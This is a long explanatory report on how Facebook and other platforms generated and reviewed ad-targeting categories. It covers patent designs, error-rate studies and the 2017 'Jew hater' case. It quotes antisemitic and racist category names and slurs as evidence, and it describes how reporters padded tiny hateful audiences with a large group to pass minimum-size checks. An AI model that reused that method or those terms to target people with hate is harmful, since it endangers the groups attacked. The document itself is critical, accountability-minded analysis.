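# Automatically generated ad-targeting categories on social platforms and the human review of them

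## How ads are targeted, and the two points at which they are checked

Social platforms such as Facebook and TikTok sell advertisers access to particular groups of users. The advertiser picks from a menu of targeting categories, which are named groups of users, such as people interested in sailing. Software creates many of these categories from what people post, like, join or write in their profiles, which helps explain why the menu is so long. *Exploring the Online Micro-targeting Practices of Small, Medium, and Large Businesses* (Chouaki, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of attributes Facebook offers at more than 240,000.

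In 2018, days after a gunman killed 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh, the news site The Intercept found "white genocide conspiracy theory" among the targeting categories Facebook offered advertisers. The company deleted it and apologised. Its spokesman Joe Osborne said that people ultimately approve every newly added interest, but that this one should never have been in the system, according to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Allowed Advertisers to Target 'White Genocide' Enthusiasts*. Either somebody at Facebook had considered the phrase and approved it, or the review was too cursory to count as considering it. Understanding how either could happen requires knowing how advertisers buy ads and who checks what along the way.

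### One purchase from start to finish

The owner of a small sailing school, for example, can advertise its summer courses on Facebook without speaking to anyone at the company. To open a personal advertising account, she needs only a Facebook account and a valid credit card, as Chouaki and colleagues describe, and the account gives her the same targeting categories that a registered business gets. In Ads Manager, the self-service tool, she first picks an objective: making the school known, getting people to consider it, or getting them to sign up. Then she sets a budget, dates, a maximum bid and an audience.

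She types "sailing" into the search box and finds an interest of that name. This is an inferred interest, a targeting category that software assigns to users based on their activity, without their declaring it. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says in its developer guide *Basic Targeting* that it draws these interests from a person's timeline, the Pages they have liked, and keywords associated with Pages or apps they use. The school's audience may therefore include people who sail, people who follow a regatta because a cousin races in it, and people the software has categorized wrongly.

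The menu also includes self-reported terms, which are targeting categories taken from what users typed in a profile field such as employer or field of study. The owner might target people who listed a boatyard as their employer. But users can also enter jokes and abuse in these fields. Fortune (2017), citing an investigation by the newsroom ProPublica, reported that until September 2017 advertisers could target people who had entered "NaziParty" as their employer. The owner can also skip the menu and upload a list of her past pupils to create a custom audience, a group the advertiser assembles from its own records or from people who have already interacted with it.

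As the owner chooses categories, the tool shows her the audience size, which is the platform's estimate of how many users they would reach. In October 2021, Facebook renamed this figure from Potential Reach to Estimated Audience Size and began to show a range instead of a single number (Facebook, 2021). TikTok also shows an estimate, based partly on how many people saw ads in its apps over the past 30 days, and marks a small result "Too Narrow", according to its *Audience Size Estimation Overview*. The owner can't see who is in the audience, or what they did that led the platform to put them in those categories.

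If the number looks small, the tool offers more categories to add. Once an advertiser has chosen a few, Meta's system suggests 30 more by default and 45 at most, according to Meta's *Detailed Targeting*. In the sample that Meta gives developers in *Targeting Search*, the first suggestion for someone who has chosen "Basketball" is "la biblia", Spanish for the Bible, with an audience of 7.4 million. It comes ahead of rugby, netball and a South African football club. The sample is probably old, since it gives single numbers for audience size rather than ranges. The words "basketball" and "Bible" aren't related in meaning, so the obvious guess is that many of the same users carry both labels.

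This matters for review because a harmless category can enlarge a harmful one. Gizmodo Australia noted that in the 2018 purchase, Facebook's tool suggested that The Intercept add "South Africa" and The Daily Caller, a conservative site. A reviewer who looked at "South Africa" alone would have had no reason to object to it, because the problem was its pairing with the harmful category.

Platforms refuse or discourage very small audiences, so advertisers must sometimes widen theirs. A custom audience generally needs at least 1,000 people, according to Audiense's *The estimated size of my custom audience on Meta doesn't show up*, though this is a marketing vendor's rule of thumb and not Meta's own statement. In searches for employers, job titles, schools and fields of study, Meta by default filters out results with fewer than 2,000 people because it considers them less meaningful. Such a minimum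 makes a rare, offensive profile entry harder to find on its own, but it offers no protection once enough people share the entry or an advertiser combines several small groups into one audience.

The owner now writes her text, adds a photograph, a link to her website and a button, and submits the ad. If the platform accepts it, ad delivery begins, in which the platform uses an auction and predictions to choose which users in the permitted audience see an ad. According to Chouaki and colleagues, the outcome of Facebook's auction depends on three things: the bid; the estimated action rate, which is a prediction of whether a particular person will respond to a particular ad; and ad quality, which is based partly on feedback from people who have viewed or hidden the ad. The sailing school can therefore beat a higher bidder if the software predicts that the user is more likely to book a lesson.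 Each showing also gives the system more data for its predictions, so the people who see the ad can come to differ considerably from a random sample of the audience the owner picked.

A platform may also show an ad to people outside the categories the advertiser chose, which is called audience expansion. Meta's system does this when it predicts better results, according to Meta's *Expanding the availability of Advantage detailed targeting* (2024).

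Many advertisers let the platform do most of the work of choosing who sees their ads. Chouaki and colleagues collected 102,000 ads from the browsers of 890 American users between November 2020 and January 2021. Only 32% of small and medium-sized businesses, and 30% of large ones, had used anything finer than age, gender and location in at least one ad. The researchers take this as a sign that advertisers prefer to leave targeting to the platform, and contrast it with an earlier study in which 64% of ads carried finer targeting. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts businesses and the second counts ads. Even on a cautious reading, a good part of the market was already doing without named categories.

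### Category review and ad review

The sailing school's owner notices one check, the wait after she submits her ad. Another should have taken place before she ever typed "sailing".

Category review is the check of a targeting category before or after the platform offers it to advertisers. Facebook has promised since 2017 that humans review every category, and in the autumn of 2018 it announced the removal of 5,000 that risked enabling abuse or discrimination, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook decided which users are interested in Nazis* (2019). The promise does not specify what reviewers look at, but Meta's developer pages give a hint. The record that an advertiser's software can retrieve for a category consists of an ID number, a name, lower and upper bounds on its size, its parent categories and a short description. In the basketball sample, the last two are blank. If staff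 work from something like this record, they are judging a name and an audience size. They cannot judge the advertisement, because nobody has written one yet, so they have to imagine how an advertiser might use the category.

A reviewer at this stage can keep a category from being offered to advertisers, remove it later, or restrict it in part. Under the statuses Meta lists, a category can stop delivering ads, close to new campaigns while existing ones continue, or remain available for including people in an audience but not for excluding them.

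A platform can use a word list for part of this work. A blocklist forbids the terms on it and allows everything else, so it catches the words somebody thought of but misses misspellings and code words. An allowlist permits only approved terms, which deals with misspellings but also shuts out every harmless category that nobody has approved yet. ProPublica's *Facebook Moves to Prevent Advertisers From Targeting Haters* reported that in 2017 Facebook removed the anti-Semitic categories ProPublica had asked about, then took a blunter step than either list by withdrawing the self-reported fields altogether until it had a process for them.

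Ad review is the separate check of an individual advertisement after an advertiser submits it. It draws on much more information than the review of targeting categories. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, in force in August 2026, ad review relies primarily on automated tools, normally finishes within 24 hours, and may cover the images, video, text, targeting information and landing page. Meta can reject the ad, restrict the account behind it, and review the ad again after it has gone live. Its rules also prohibit advertisers from using targeting options to discriminate against, harass, provoke or disparage people, or for predatory advertising.

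Ad review may examine an ad's targeting choices, so in principle it could catch a bad category that category review had let through. It failed to do so in 2018, when Facebook's advertising staff manually approved a campaign that The Intercept had labelled "White Supremacy — Test", according to the Oman Observer's *Facebook apologises for 'white supremacy' ad campaign* (2018).

Ad review and category review can't replace each other. The penalties that Meta lists for ad review apply only to the ad or the advertiser, so the category remains available to the next buyer. Category review can't stop a swindler from using an acceptable category, such as "sailing", to sell lessons that don't exist.

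### Three kinds of harm

What a reviewer should look for depends on the damage a category can do, and there is more than one sort.

Advertisers can use a category to target people with hateful or fraudulent messages. The Los Angeles Times found in 2019 that Facebook would let it aim ads at users whom the company had marked as interested in Nazis. Reviewers can often identify a hateful category like this from its name, if they recognise the name. Fraud is harder to spot at this stage because a swindler can use a respectable category.

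A category can also reveal or exploit a sensitive trait, meaning one that law or policy protects, such as health, religion, ethnicity, political opinion or sexual orientation. *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?* (2019), by Cuevas, González Cabañas and colleagues, reports that one of its authors received an ad aimed at gay people and then found that Facebook had assigned him the interest "Homosexuality", though he had never stated his orientation there. In Saudi Arabia, where homosexuality can carry the death penalty, 2.08% of Facebook users had the same label in February 2019. A reviewer who screens for hate will pass this label because the word itself is not hateful.

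Meta says that it does not use sensitive personal data for ad targeting, and that the topics an advertiser chooses don't reflect the beliefs or characteristics of the people reached. The second claim has some merit, since many people read about a subject without belonging to the group concerned. But the advertiser in that example clearly took the label to mean that the recipient was gay, and where the law punishes homosexuality, a wrong guess could endanger someone as much as a right one. Deleting the label doesn't solve the problem either, because other categories can act as proxies, reaching largely the same people without naming the sensitive trait. In a segregated city, for example, a list of postcodes can be a proxy for ethnicity.

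Finally, advertisers can use a category to exclude people from an offer. A landlord who excludes everyone interested in a particular ethnic culture keeps them from learning that the flat is vacant. They have little chance to complain because they never see the ad, and the ad itself may be faultless. Exclusion can also arise in ad delivery without the advertiser choosing it, and a review of category names could not catch this. The Intercept reported that Facebook's algorithms appeared to deliver certain housing and job ads according to race and gender stereotypes even when advertisers had asked for a broad audience.

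### What advertisers can still choose by hand in 2026

According to Meta's current developer documentation, advertisers can still target users by age, gender, interests, behaviours such as frequent travel, and location, which can range from a whole country to a 0.63-mile radius around an address. Meta's *Advanced targeting*, updated in June 2026, adds language, device, relationship status, income and life events such as a recent wedding. It also lists schools, fields of study, employers and self-declared job titles, the kinds of field that led to the 2017 scandal. An advertiser can include up to 500 custom audiences in a campaign and exclude 500 more, and can request a lookalike audience, a group of users that the software classifies as similar to an existing audience.

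Advertisers of housing, jobs and credit in the United States face a separate set of targeting restrictions. Since September 2025, Meta has also been flagging and disabling custom audiences that suggest a health condition or financial status. Meta's *Audiences Overview* gives "arthritis" and "credit score" as examples. Meta has been merging interests into larger groups too, and set January 15, 2026 as the date by which older campaigns using the affected interests would stop running, according to its *Version 24.0*. It has also been phasing out the option to exclude people by category. MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options* reports Meta's figure that the median cost per conversion (a sale or sign-up, for instance) was 22.6% lower without such exclusions. That gives Meta a commercial reason for the change, which also leaves advertisers fewer ways to discriminate.

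When Meta's automated audience selection is switched on, the advertiser's only fixed settings are location, minimum age, language and the exclusion of custom audiences, according to Meta's *Advantage+ audience*. An interest chosen by hand, such as sailing, becomes "mostly a suggestion", as the advertising trainer Jon Loomer puts it in *Detailed Targeting Is Mostly a Suggestion (And Other Updates)*.

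## How Facebook turned posts, comments and likes into categories

Outsiders can't inspect the software that assigns interests, such as sailing, to Facebook users. *How to measure musical preference on Facebook?* (2020), which compared the interests it assigned with a survey, calls the software a black box and points to patents for some idea of how it works. Facebook's patent filings from 2011 and 2012 describe a complete process for turning a sentence in a post into a group of users that an advertiser can target. They also help explain how such a group can include people who detest the thing it is named after.

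Facebook's patent filings describe a design but don't prove what the company ran in any given year. Companies file for plenty of designs that they never build. These filings are also full of phrases like "in one embodiment", and they often offer several ways of doing the same step. They are still worth following closely, because researchers who later tested Facebook from the outside found errors of the kind this design would produce.

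### From a post to an audience

*Inferring Topics from Social Networking System Communications Using Social Context* (2012) describes a way to identify the topic of a post when people write plain text without saying which subject they mean, and many words have several meanings. It is the international version of an application filed in June 2011. Deeter and Duong (2017) is the American patent under the same title. *Providing Content Using Inferred Topics Extracted from Communications* (Rajaram, Wu and colleagues, 2014), an application filed in August 2012, describes how to turn the topics of posts into audiences for ads.

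Suppose a woman in a coastal town posts "Keep the whalers out of our harbour!" The post and all the numbers attached to it below are invented, but the steps come from the filings.

The software breaks the post into terms and picks one whose meaning it will try to determine, which the inventors call the anchor term. It may discard minor words first. *Suggesting Tags in Status Messages Based on Social Context* (Deeter and Schacht, 2012), a companion filing, claims a version that drops articles, prepositions, adverbs and pronouns. The strictest version in the 2011 filing keeps only nouns. That leaves "whalers" and "harbour", the same two words it would leave from "Welcome the whalers back to our harbour!" The software takes "whalers" as its anchor term.

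It then looks the term up in a dictionary of topics. The inventors suggest building this dictionary from Wikipedia, with an entry for each article and a connection wherever one article links to another. In their example, "Go Sharks!" brings up the animal, the San Jose hockey team, loan sharks and the expression "jumping the shark". For "whalers", the software might find a whaling ship, Boston Whaler motorboats, the bronze whaler shark and the Hartford Whalers, a former hockey team.

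The software can shorten the list using a category tree, which places each dictionary entry under a broader one. The distance between two entries is the number of links on the shortest path between them. The software measures how far each candidate is from the other words in the post, here "harbour", and discards the distant ones. The inventors mention an average distance of five or more as a possible cut-off.

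The remaining candidates start with equal scores, such as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and context raises or lowers them. Context includes the other words in the post, the writer's profile, the date, what people across the platform are writing, and what her friends mean by the same word. Suppose this woman lists marine wildlife among her interests, and several of her friends have recently been posting about whaling ships.

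| Candidate topic | Distance from "harbour" (invented) | Score after context (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Whaling ship | 2 | 0.8 |
| Bronze whaler (shark) | 4 | 0.6 |
| Boston Whaler (motorboat) | 3 | 0.4 |
| Hartford Whalers (hockey team) | 7 | discarded |

The whaling ship gets the highest score. The scores don't have to add up to 1. In the inventors' own example, the post "Watching California-Stanford football! Go bears!" gets 85% for the University of California and 36% for the state of California, a total of 121%.

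Rajaram and colleagues then add an optional filter, meant to keep a topic only when the user writes about it positively. "Magic Mike was awesome!" passes the filter and suggests an interest in the film. The filter may recognise negative posts by blacklisted keywords, profanity or a blacklist of writers. The post by the woman in the coastal town contains no profanity, so it also passes unless it contains a blacklisted keyword.

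The software then adds broader topics. In the inventors' example, a photo captioned "My Mini Cooper" produces the topics "car" and "British" as well as the model itself, so advertisers interested in either broader topic can reach the user. The whaling post might produce "whaling" and the broader topic "hunting".

One post may not be enough to label a user. The software gives each user a topic association score, which can depend on how often and how recently they have engaged with the topic, their other activity on the platform, and how many of their friends have the same label. Suppose each post or comment about whaling adds 0.1 to the user's score for both topics, and the threshold for a label is 0.6. The woman writes seven posts during her month of campaigning, so she reaches 0.7 and gets both labels, while a neighbour who complains about the whalers once stays at 0.1 and gets neither.

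Finally, the software groups the people with high scores into what the inventors call a targeting cluster. When a gun shop asks for people interested in hunting, that group includes the campaigner.

### What Facebook told its users

Facebook did give users a reason for each interest, if they knew where to look. González Cabañas, Cuevas and Cuevas (2018), in *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe*, studied more than 5.5 million interests assigned to over 4,500 people who had installed the team's browser extension. Some 126,000 of the interests were distinct. When a user held the mouse over one of them, a short explanation appeared, and the researchers found six versions of it:

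- the user had added the interest herself;
- she had clicked on a related ad;
- she had installed a particular app;
- she had liked a related Page;
- she had made related comments, posts, shares or reactions;
- Facebook thought the interest might be relevant because of what she did on the site, such as the Pages she liked or the ads she clicked.

Under the fifth reason, as in the patents, writing about a subject could be enough for Facebook to assign a user that interest. The comment or reaction only has to be "related to" the interest, so a furious comment or an angry-face reaction could count.

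These explanations are the company's own account of its software, and they leave some things unclear, including whether browsing elsewhere on the web counted. González Cabañas and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Facebook drew interests from outside websites and apps as well as from its own, while the follow-up by Cuevas and colleagues mentions only activity on Facebook. According to Chouaki and colleagues, Facebook can observe people on other sites but claims to infer interests only from what they do on its own. None of the six reasons mentions browsing elsewhere, which fits the company's claim, but the sixth is vague enough that it could include it.

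### How often the interests were wrong

Aafaq Sabir, Evan Lafontaine and Anupam Das at North Carolina State University ran the best test of the software's accuracy, which the university summarised in *New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target*. They created 14 new Facebook accounts, controlled everything each account did, and recorded which interests Facebook assigned to it. This let them trace an interest to the action that had caused it, which nobody can do reliably with an ordinary user's history. Just scrolling through a page could produce an interest. The researchers judged 33.22% of the interests on these accounts inaccurate or irrelevant.

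New accounts give the software little data, so it might be more accurate with real people's accounts. The team recruited 146 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them about the interests listed in their own accounts. They said 29.3% of those interests were wrong. People who do paid tasks online aren't a random sample of Facebook's users, and some participants may have forgotten or denied a real interest. But the two methods have different weaknesses and gave similar results, so an error rate of around 30% seems believable for that period.

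Social Media Today's *So how accurate are Facebook's ad targeting options anyway?* quotes two of the mistakes. After an account visited the Page of Apple, the technology company, Facebook gave it an interest in apples, the fruit. The dictionary and context scores in the 2011 design are meant to choose between those two meanings. A visit to a company's own Page shouldn't be ambiguous, which suggests that the software matched the name and ignored its source. In the other case, the researchers left a negative comment on a Harry Potter page and received interests in Harry Potter and in Daniel Radcliffe, the films' lead actor.

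Other evidence suggests that the software assigned too many interests. In *How to measure musical preference on Facebook?*, Facebook's advertising data linked 81% of respondents to rock music and about one in four to classical music, the least common genre. The data overstated the popularity of rock, electronic music and hip-hop compared with the same people's survey answers.

Measured accuracy depends on what counts as accurate. *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (Farke and Golla, 2023) cites earlier research on Facebook, Google and two data companies in which people were strongly interested in only 27% of the interests in their profiles. This sounds much worse than the North Carolina result partly because it counts only strong interests. A label that matches a mild interest isn't wrong, though it isn't very useful.

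Most of the labels also had little to do with the ads people saw. In *Large-scale analysis of user exposure to online advertising in Facebook*, Arrate, González Cabañas and colleagues (2018) used the same browser extension to collect more than 7 million ads shown to over 5,000 people between October 2016 and May 2018. The median user had 320 active interests. For the 1,939 users who had received at least 320 ads, the researchers compared each interest with the subject of the advertisers' websites and scored how similar they were in meaning, from −1 to 1. For example, "art" and "sculpture" score 0.7, and "art" and "interior design" score 0.5.

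At a threshold of 0.5, 22.76% of the median user's interests were related to at least one ad the user received. That share fell to 5.38% at 0.7, and to 0.71% when the researchers required near-synonyms. Even at the loosest threshold, about 247 of the 320 interests matched no ad. The researchers conclude that Facebook "overprofiled" its users, and point to 1,202 people in their data who had each accumulated more than 1,000 interests over time.

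The measure is rough because it sorts advertisers' websites into only 109 subjects, so a very specific interest may fail to match an ad that a person would consider relevant. It also can't establish that advertisers never bought the unused categories, since an interest that brought one user no ads may have brought another user several. Still, each label lets advertisers target that user, and for most users, most of the labels seem to have earned Facebook little or nothing. Facebook could probably have made the list safer by removing many interests without advertisers noticing.

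### Why critics end up among supporters

Sabir explains the Harry Potter mistake with the example of a person who posts about how much she dislikes green cheese. The software detects the topic but not the dislike, so she starts to see ads for green cheese.

A topic detector identifies what a text is about, not whether the writer approves of it, and the patents' design discards the writer's attitude early. If the software keeps only nouns, "keep out" disappears at the first step. If it keeps more words, it uses them to determine which kind of whaler the writer means, and a post against whaling helps with that as much as a post in favour. Friends' posts help in the same way, because people in an anti-whaling group often talk about whaling. The association score then rises with frequency, so a campaigner who posts every day will outscore a retired whaler who mentions his old trade twice a year.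 The most committed opponents are therefore among the most likely to get the label.

The optional filter of Rajaram and colleagues shows that people at Facebook knew about the problem by 2012. The Harry Potter comment suggests that no such filter was working reliably ten years later. Even a good filter would solve only part of the problem, because the tone of a text can differ from its position. "Wonderful news, the court has stopped the whalers" is cheerful and against whaling, while "Heartbroken that they've banned whaling" is sad and in favour. Software has to identify what the writer is happy or sad about, which a list of bad words can't do. When a user has only scrolled or clicked, there is no text to analyse.

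This matters little for most advertising. Someone who campaigns against whaling may be an ideal customer for a whale-watching trip, and people who hate a football club often watch its matches. Facebook therefore had little commercial reason to separate people who like a subject from people who oppose it. The 2012 filing also provides for machine learning that adjusts the association scores based on how people respond to ads. Under that rule, angry posts would still count as evidence of interest as long as the people who wrote them clicked on the ads.

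A category named after a racist theory will contain people who believe the theory, along with the reporters, historians and anti-racist campaigners who write about it. Meta's point that a topic doesn't reflect the beliefs of the people reached holds here too, but a recruiter for the movement can still use the category if it has a higher share of believers than the general public, even if some ads are wasted on the rest. The presence of critics therefore doesn't make the category safe to sell, and people who oppose the movement may get its ads because they spoke out against it.

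### An open-ended list and a fixed one

Facebook's list of interests had no set length. González Cabañas and colleagues describe hundreds of thousands of interests under 14 top-level headings, one of which was "Empty". *Facebook's advertising WAIST tags*, a case study from the Australian research centre ADM+S, calls the interests a "constantly expanding list of terms". The fields that users filled in themselves were even more open-ended.

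Google worked from a fixed list. When Farke and Golla ran their study in May 2022, the list had about 2,453 interests, which branched out from 26 broad topics such as "Arts & Entertainment" through as many as eight levels. A person who watched *Star Wars* would get "Science Fiction & Fantasy Films". The 133 participants who had personalised ads switched on had a median of 180 interests, but these were much more general than Facebook's. Participants who tried to guess which interests their own searches and videos had produced were right only 21% of the time, often because they named a particular sports team where Google had put "sports". Google also went beyond the fixed list by labelling people with the names of individual advertisers, such as Samsung Electronics.

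A reviewer who spent one minute on each label could read Google's list in about 41 hours. The 240,000 attributes that Chouaki and colleagues counted at Facebook would take 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. That is a small expense for a company of Facebook's size, so the length of the list is a weak excuse for a bad category. But the list kept growing, so the work never ended. Some labels would also need far more than the minute that is plenty for "sailing", such as an obscure name in a language the reviewer can't read.

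The two lists also require human review at different stages. People write the labels on a fixed list before the software sorts users into them, so a hateful label appears only if somebody adds it. On an open-ended list, the software generates the labels and a person has to notice the bad ones afterwards. The Wikipedia dictionary in the 2011 filing would make this harder, because an encyclopaedia should cover massacres, racist movements and conspiracy theories, most of which have no use as advertising categories. If Facebook built its dictionary this way, each of those subjects was a possible interest from the start and remained one until somebody removed it.

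With a fixed list, as with any allowlist, a shop that sells rigging for wooden boats can't target people who like such boats unless someone thought to include that interest. Meta has nevertheless moved some way towards Google's model by merging interests into larger groups. Its reviewers now have fewer names to read, but they must also check what each group contains, because a group with a harmless name may include an interest they would have rejected on its own.

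## "Jew hater" and other terms taken from user profiles, 2017

Facebook's software inferred an interest in whaling from the campaigner's posts about whalers, but it took other targeting terms directly from the employer, school, job title or field of study that users typed into their profiles. Advertisers could select these self-reported terms, and in September 2017 ProPublica showed how little Facebook had checked them.

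### How ProPublica bought the ads

Acting on a tip, ProPublica's reporters logged in to Facebook's ad tool and found a targeting category named "Jew hater" with 2,274 people in it. The category was too small to target on its own, so the tool suggested adding "Second Amendment", named after the part of the US Constitution that protects gun ownership. This would have raised the audience to 119,000, with about 2% of them from "Jew hater". ProPublica presumed that the software had found a correlation between gun enthusiasts and anti-Semites. But in a group of 2,274, a few hundred shared members might be enough to produce a correlation, so the suggestion provides almost no evidence about gun owners in general.

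They looked for closer matches instead. Typing "jew h" brought up two more categories, and "Hitler" brought up another. The table lists what they put into the first ad. The running totals are simple sums and would count anyone in two groups twice.

| Category | Type | People | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jew hater | Field of study | 2,274 | 2,274 |
| How to burn jews | Field of study | 2 | 2,276 |
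| History of "why jews ruin the world" | Field of study | 1 | 2,277 |
| Hitler did nothing wrong | Field of study | 15 | 2,292 |
| German Schutzstaffel (the SS) | Employer | 3,194 | 5,486 |
| Nazi Party | Employer | 2,449 | 7,935 |
| National Democratic Party of Germany | Interest | 194,600 | 202,535 |

An audience of nearly 8,000 people was still too small for the tool, so the reporters added users interested in the National Democratic Party, a far-right German party, and the tool accepted the audience. Facebook approved their ad, which promoted an unrelated ProPublica article, within 15 minutes. It also approved two more ads that combined "Jew hater" with other terms. The three ads together cost $30, reached 5,897 people and drew 101 clicks. Most of those people may have been reached through their interest in the party, since that group outnumbered the other six by about 25 to 1 in the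 first ad.

A buyer could therefore get around the minimum audience size with a few extra clicks. The minimum applied to the whole audience, so adding one large group was enough to include any number of tiny ones. Slate's *Facebook's Offensive Ad Targeting Options Go Far Beyond "Jew Haters"* (2017) confirmed this about an hour after ProPublica published. Slate picked 18 hateful categories that together contained fewer than 1,000 people, including 123 who had listed "Ku-Klux-Klan" as their employer. The tool showed that the audience was too small. Slate added the same German party, which brought the total to 135,000, and Facebook approved the ad one minute later.

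The rule made the small groups harder to reach, because advertisers would spend much of their budget on other people, but a real recruiter might not mind. He would meet the minimum by adding the most similar large group he could find, and followers of a far-right party could be better prospects than people who had typed something vile into a profile, some of them as a joke.

### The dispute over the word "algorithm"

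ProPublica reported that an algorithm, rather than people, had created the categories. Facebook disputed this in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Facebook allowed advertisements to target "Jew haters," report says*. The company said that users might have typed descriptions such as "Jew hater" into their profiles, which would then appear to advertisers as possible audiences, "but there's no algorithm involved". Pullen's (2017) *Facebook Ads Could Be Programmed to Reach 'Jew Haters' and 'NaziParty' Workers* initially reported that Facebook had blamed an algorithm, and Fortune then corrected the story.

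ProPublica and Facebook largely agreed about what had happened. ProPublica used "algorithm" to mean an automatic procedure that turns profile entries into advertising categories without anyone deciding to offer them. Facebook seems to have meant software that draws conclusions about people, such as the software that assigned inferred interests. These 2,274 users had written in their own profiles that they hated Jews, so no software had inferred it.

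ProPublica's usage is the ordinary one in computing, where even a program that only copies text follows an algorithm. Facebook's distinction still matters for the remedy. The software had recorded these entries correctly, so better inference wouldn't have helped. The company needed a person or a program to screen profile entries before they appeared in the ad-targeting menu. But Facebook's wording also directed attention to the users, who had typed a phrase into a profile and had no say in whether Facebook sold access to the people who typed it.

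Some of what the reporters saw also went beyond copying terms from profiles. Facebook's approval screen for the first ad replaced "Jew hater" with "Antysemityzm", the Polish word for anti-Semitism, and made similar substitutions for the other two. Software had most likely matched the phrase to a broader topic, much as Facebook's patent filings propose. When Slate searched for "fourteen words", a white nationalist slogan, the tool suggested people who had listed their employer as "14/88", a neo-Nazi code. The two phrases share no words, so the tool must have connected them some other way. "Second Amendment" was clearly a software suggestion.

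### Three million terms removed, 5,000 restored

Facebook first deleted the anti-Semitic categories that ProPublica had asked about, but Slate's test showed that other hateful categories remained. Searching for such categories is unreliable because the searcher has to guess how people worded them. ProPublica had searched for "Muslim haters" and found nothing, while Slate soon found "Killing Hajis" and "Kill Muslimic Radicals".

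The company then withdrew the self-reported fields altogether. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, wrote that deleting the terms "was not totally effective", according to JTA. MarTech's *Facebook's removal of 4 ad targeting options* reported that the withdrawal at first applied only to new campaigns, so ads already using the fields kept running. *Contrary to Reports*, a blog post by the marketing agency Aimclear and so a weaker source, reported that advertisers could still find employers and job titles through the general search box.

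A week after ProPublica's article, Facebook told developers in *Self-Reported Targeting* (Dunn, 2017) that it had removed more than 3 million terms drawn from the profile fields for school, field of study, employer and job title. After a manual review, it was restoring about 5,000 of the most commonly used terms, such as "student", "nurse" and "marketer". It would also pause any campaign that used a rejected term until the advertiser removed it.

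Facebook restored 5,000 of the 3 million terms, or one in 600. It had moved from open entry to an allowlist. Under open entry, a single user could add a term to the advertisers' menu by typing it, as "History of 'why jews ruin the world'" shows.

According to Facebook, only a small percentage of people had entered anything offensive, so nearly all the terms it removed were harmless. The sailing school could no longer target the staff of a local boatyard unless the boatyard was on the list. Advertisers probably lost much less than 99.8% of the value, though, because Facebook chose the terms they used most for the list, and many of the others must have matched only a few people.

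The allowlist also made human review manageable. At one minute per term, one person would need about 83 hours to check 5,000 terms, and a small team could do that in the six days between the withdrawal and the restoration. Checking all 3 million would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The size of the old menu may also explain why ProPublica found no anti-Semitic categories among the more than 29,000 Facebook ad categories it collected in 2016. If the self-reported terms already numbered in the millions, that collection covered less than 1% of them.

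### The promise of human review

According to Dunn, Facebook was "adding more human review and oversight to our automated processes", which would check new targeting options before advertisers could see them. That could mean a person looks at every option, or that software does the checking and people supervise it. Fox Business' *Facebook Looks to Curtail Ads Targeting Users Interested in Anti-Semitic Topics*, a Dow Jones report, describes Sandberg's promise as "more manual reviews", which is also ambiguous. She didn't say how many reviewers Facebook would add, and a spokeswoman declined to comment.

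The promise also concerned new options, not the inferred interests advertisers could already select. The manual review that produced the 5,000 terms covered job titles, employers and education fields, according to AdExchanger's *Facebook Promises Tighter Controls Following Racist Ad Targeting Debacle*. A year later, Facebook's reviewers approved "white genocide conspiracy theory".

In October 2017, Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) also announced that ads with certain types of targeting would need additional approval by a person, because an ad's message and its audience can be harmful together even when neither is harmful alone. It isn't clear that ProPublica's ad would have failed such a test, because it promoted an ordinary news article and only its audience was objectionable.

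Meta offers the self-reported fields again in 2026. Its default 2,000-person filter would have hidden most of the terms that ProPublica and Slate found, but not "Jew hater", "Nazi Party" or "German Schutzstaffel". Excluding those terms requires judging the words themselves.

### The reporting programme that Sandberg announced

Sandberg wrote of the problem, "We did not find it ourselves", according to the Dow Jones report. She announced tighter enforcement, more human review and a programme to encourage users to report abuses of the advertising system (Jenkins, 2017, *Read Sheryl Sandberg's Full Letter Addressing Facebook's 'Jew-Haters' Ad Scandal*).

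Facebook doesn't appear to have launched it, at least not publicly. According to Facebook's *Updates to Our Ad Targeting* (2017), advertisers could already report inappropriate targeting fields through the ads interface or the Help Center. But that relied on reports from the people buying the categories, and an advertiser who wants to reach Nazis has no reason to report a category that helps him do it.

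Facebook's closest program to a reward for reporting offensive ad categories was the Data Abuse Bounty, which followed the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. According to Greene's *Data Abuse Bounty*, the program rewards people who can prove that an app on Facebook's platform passed users' data to someone else to be sold, stolen, or used for scams or political influence. Finding "Jew hater" in the ad tool would not have qualified.

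Facebook had the experience to run a bounty programme for ads, since it had long paid outsiders who found security flaws. In 2021 it received around 25,000 reports and paid bounties on more than 800 of them (Meta, 2021). Outsiders were also good at finding offensive ad categories, as Slate found its 18 in only a few minutes.

Paying people to report offensive categories would have been open to abuse while users could enter any text in their profiles, because anyone could have typed in a slur, waited for it to become a targeting category and claimed the reward. The allowlist removed that problem, so the programme would have been more practical after September 2017.

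### Keywords at Google and Twitter

Within a day or so of ProPublica's article, reporters found similar problems at Google and Twitter, but there advertisers were choosing keywords rather than stored categories. A stored category has a name, a size and a group of users before any advertiser selects it, so a reviewer can examine it in advance. A keyword is a word or phrase that the advertiser supplies and the platform matches to what people type or read. Google matches it to searches, many of which nobody has made yet when the advertiser supplies the keyword.

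BuzzFeed News' *Google Allowed Advertisers To Target People Searching Racist Phrases* describes an ad campaign that reporters built largely from Google's suggestions. When they entered "why do jews ruin everything", the tool suggested 77 more keywords, including "jewish parasites". Entering "White people ruin" produced 14 suggestions, including "black people ruin neighborhoods". The ads appeared 17 times before Google disabled all but one of the keywords, following an inquiry from BuzzFeed.

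Google's tool bases its suggestions on search trends and the text of the page the ad links to, and BuzzFeed had linked its ad to a news story containing relevant language. Some of the 77 suggestions may therefore have come from that story, though Google didn't use this as a defence. Its head of advertising, Sridhar Ramaswamy, said that ads hadn't run against the vast majority of the keywords, but that the company hadn't caught all the offensive suggestions and had now turned them off.

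When BuzzFeed tried the hateful categories that Slate had found on Facebook, Google's filters blocked three. Google accepted the rest, warning only that few people searched for them.

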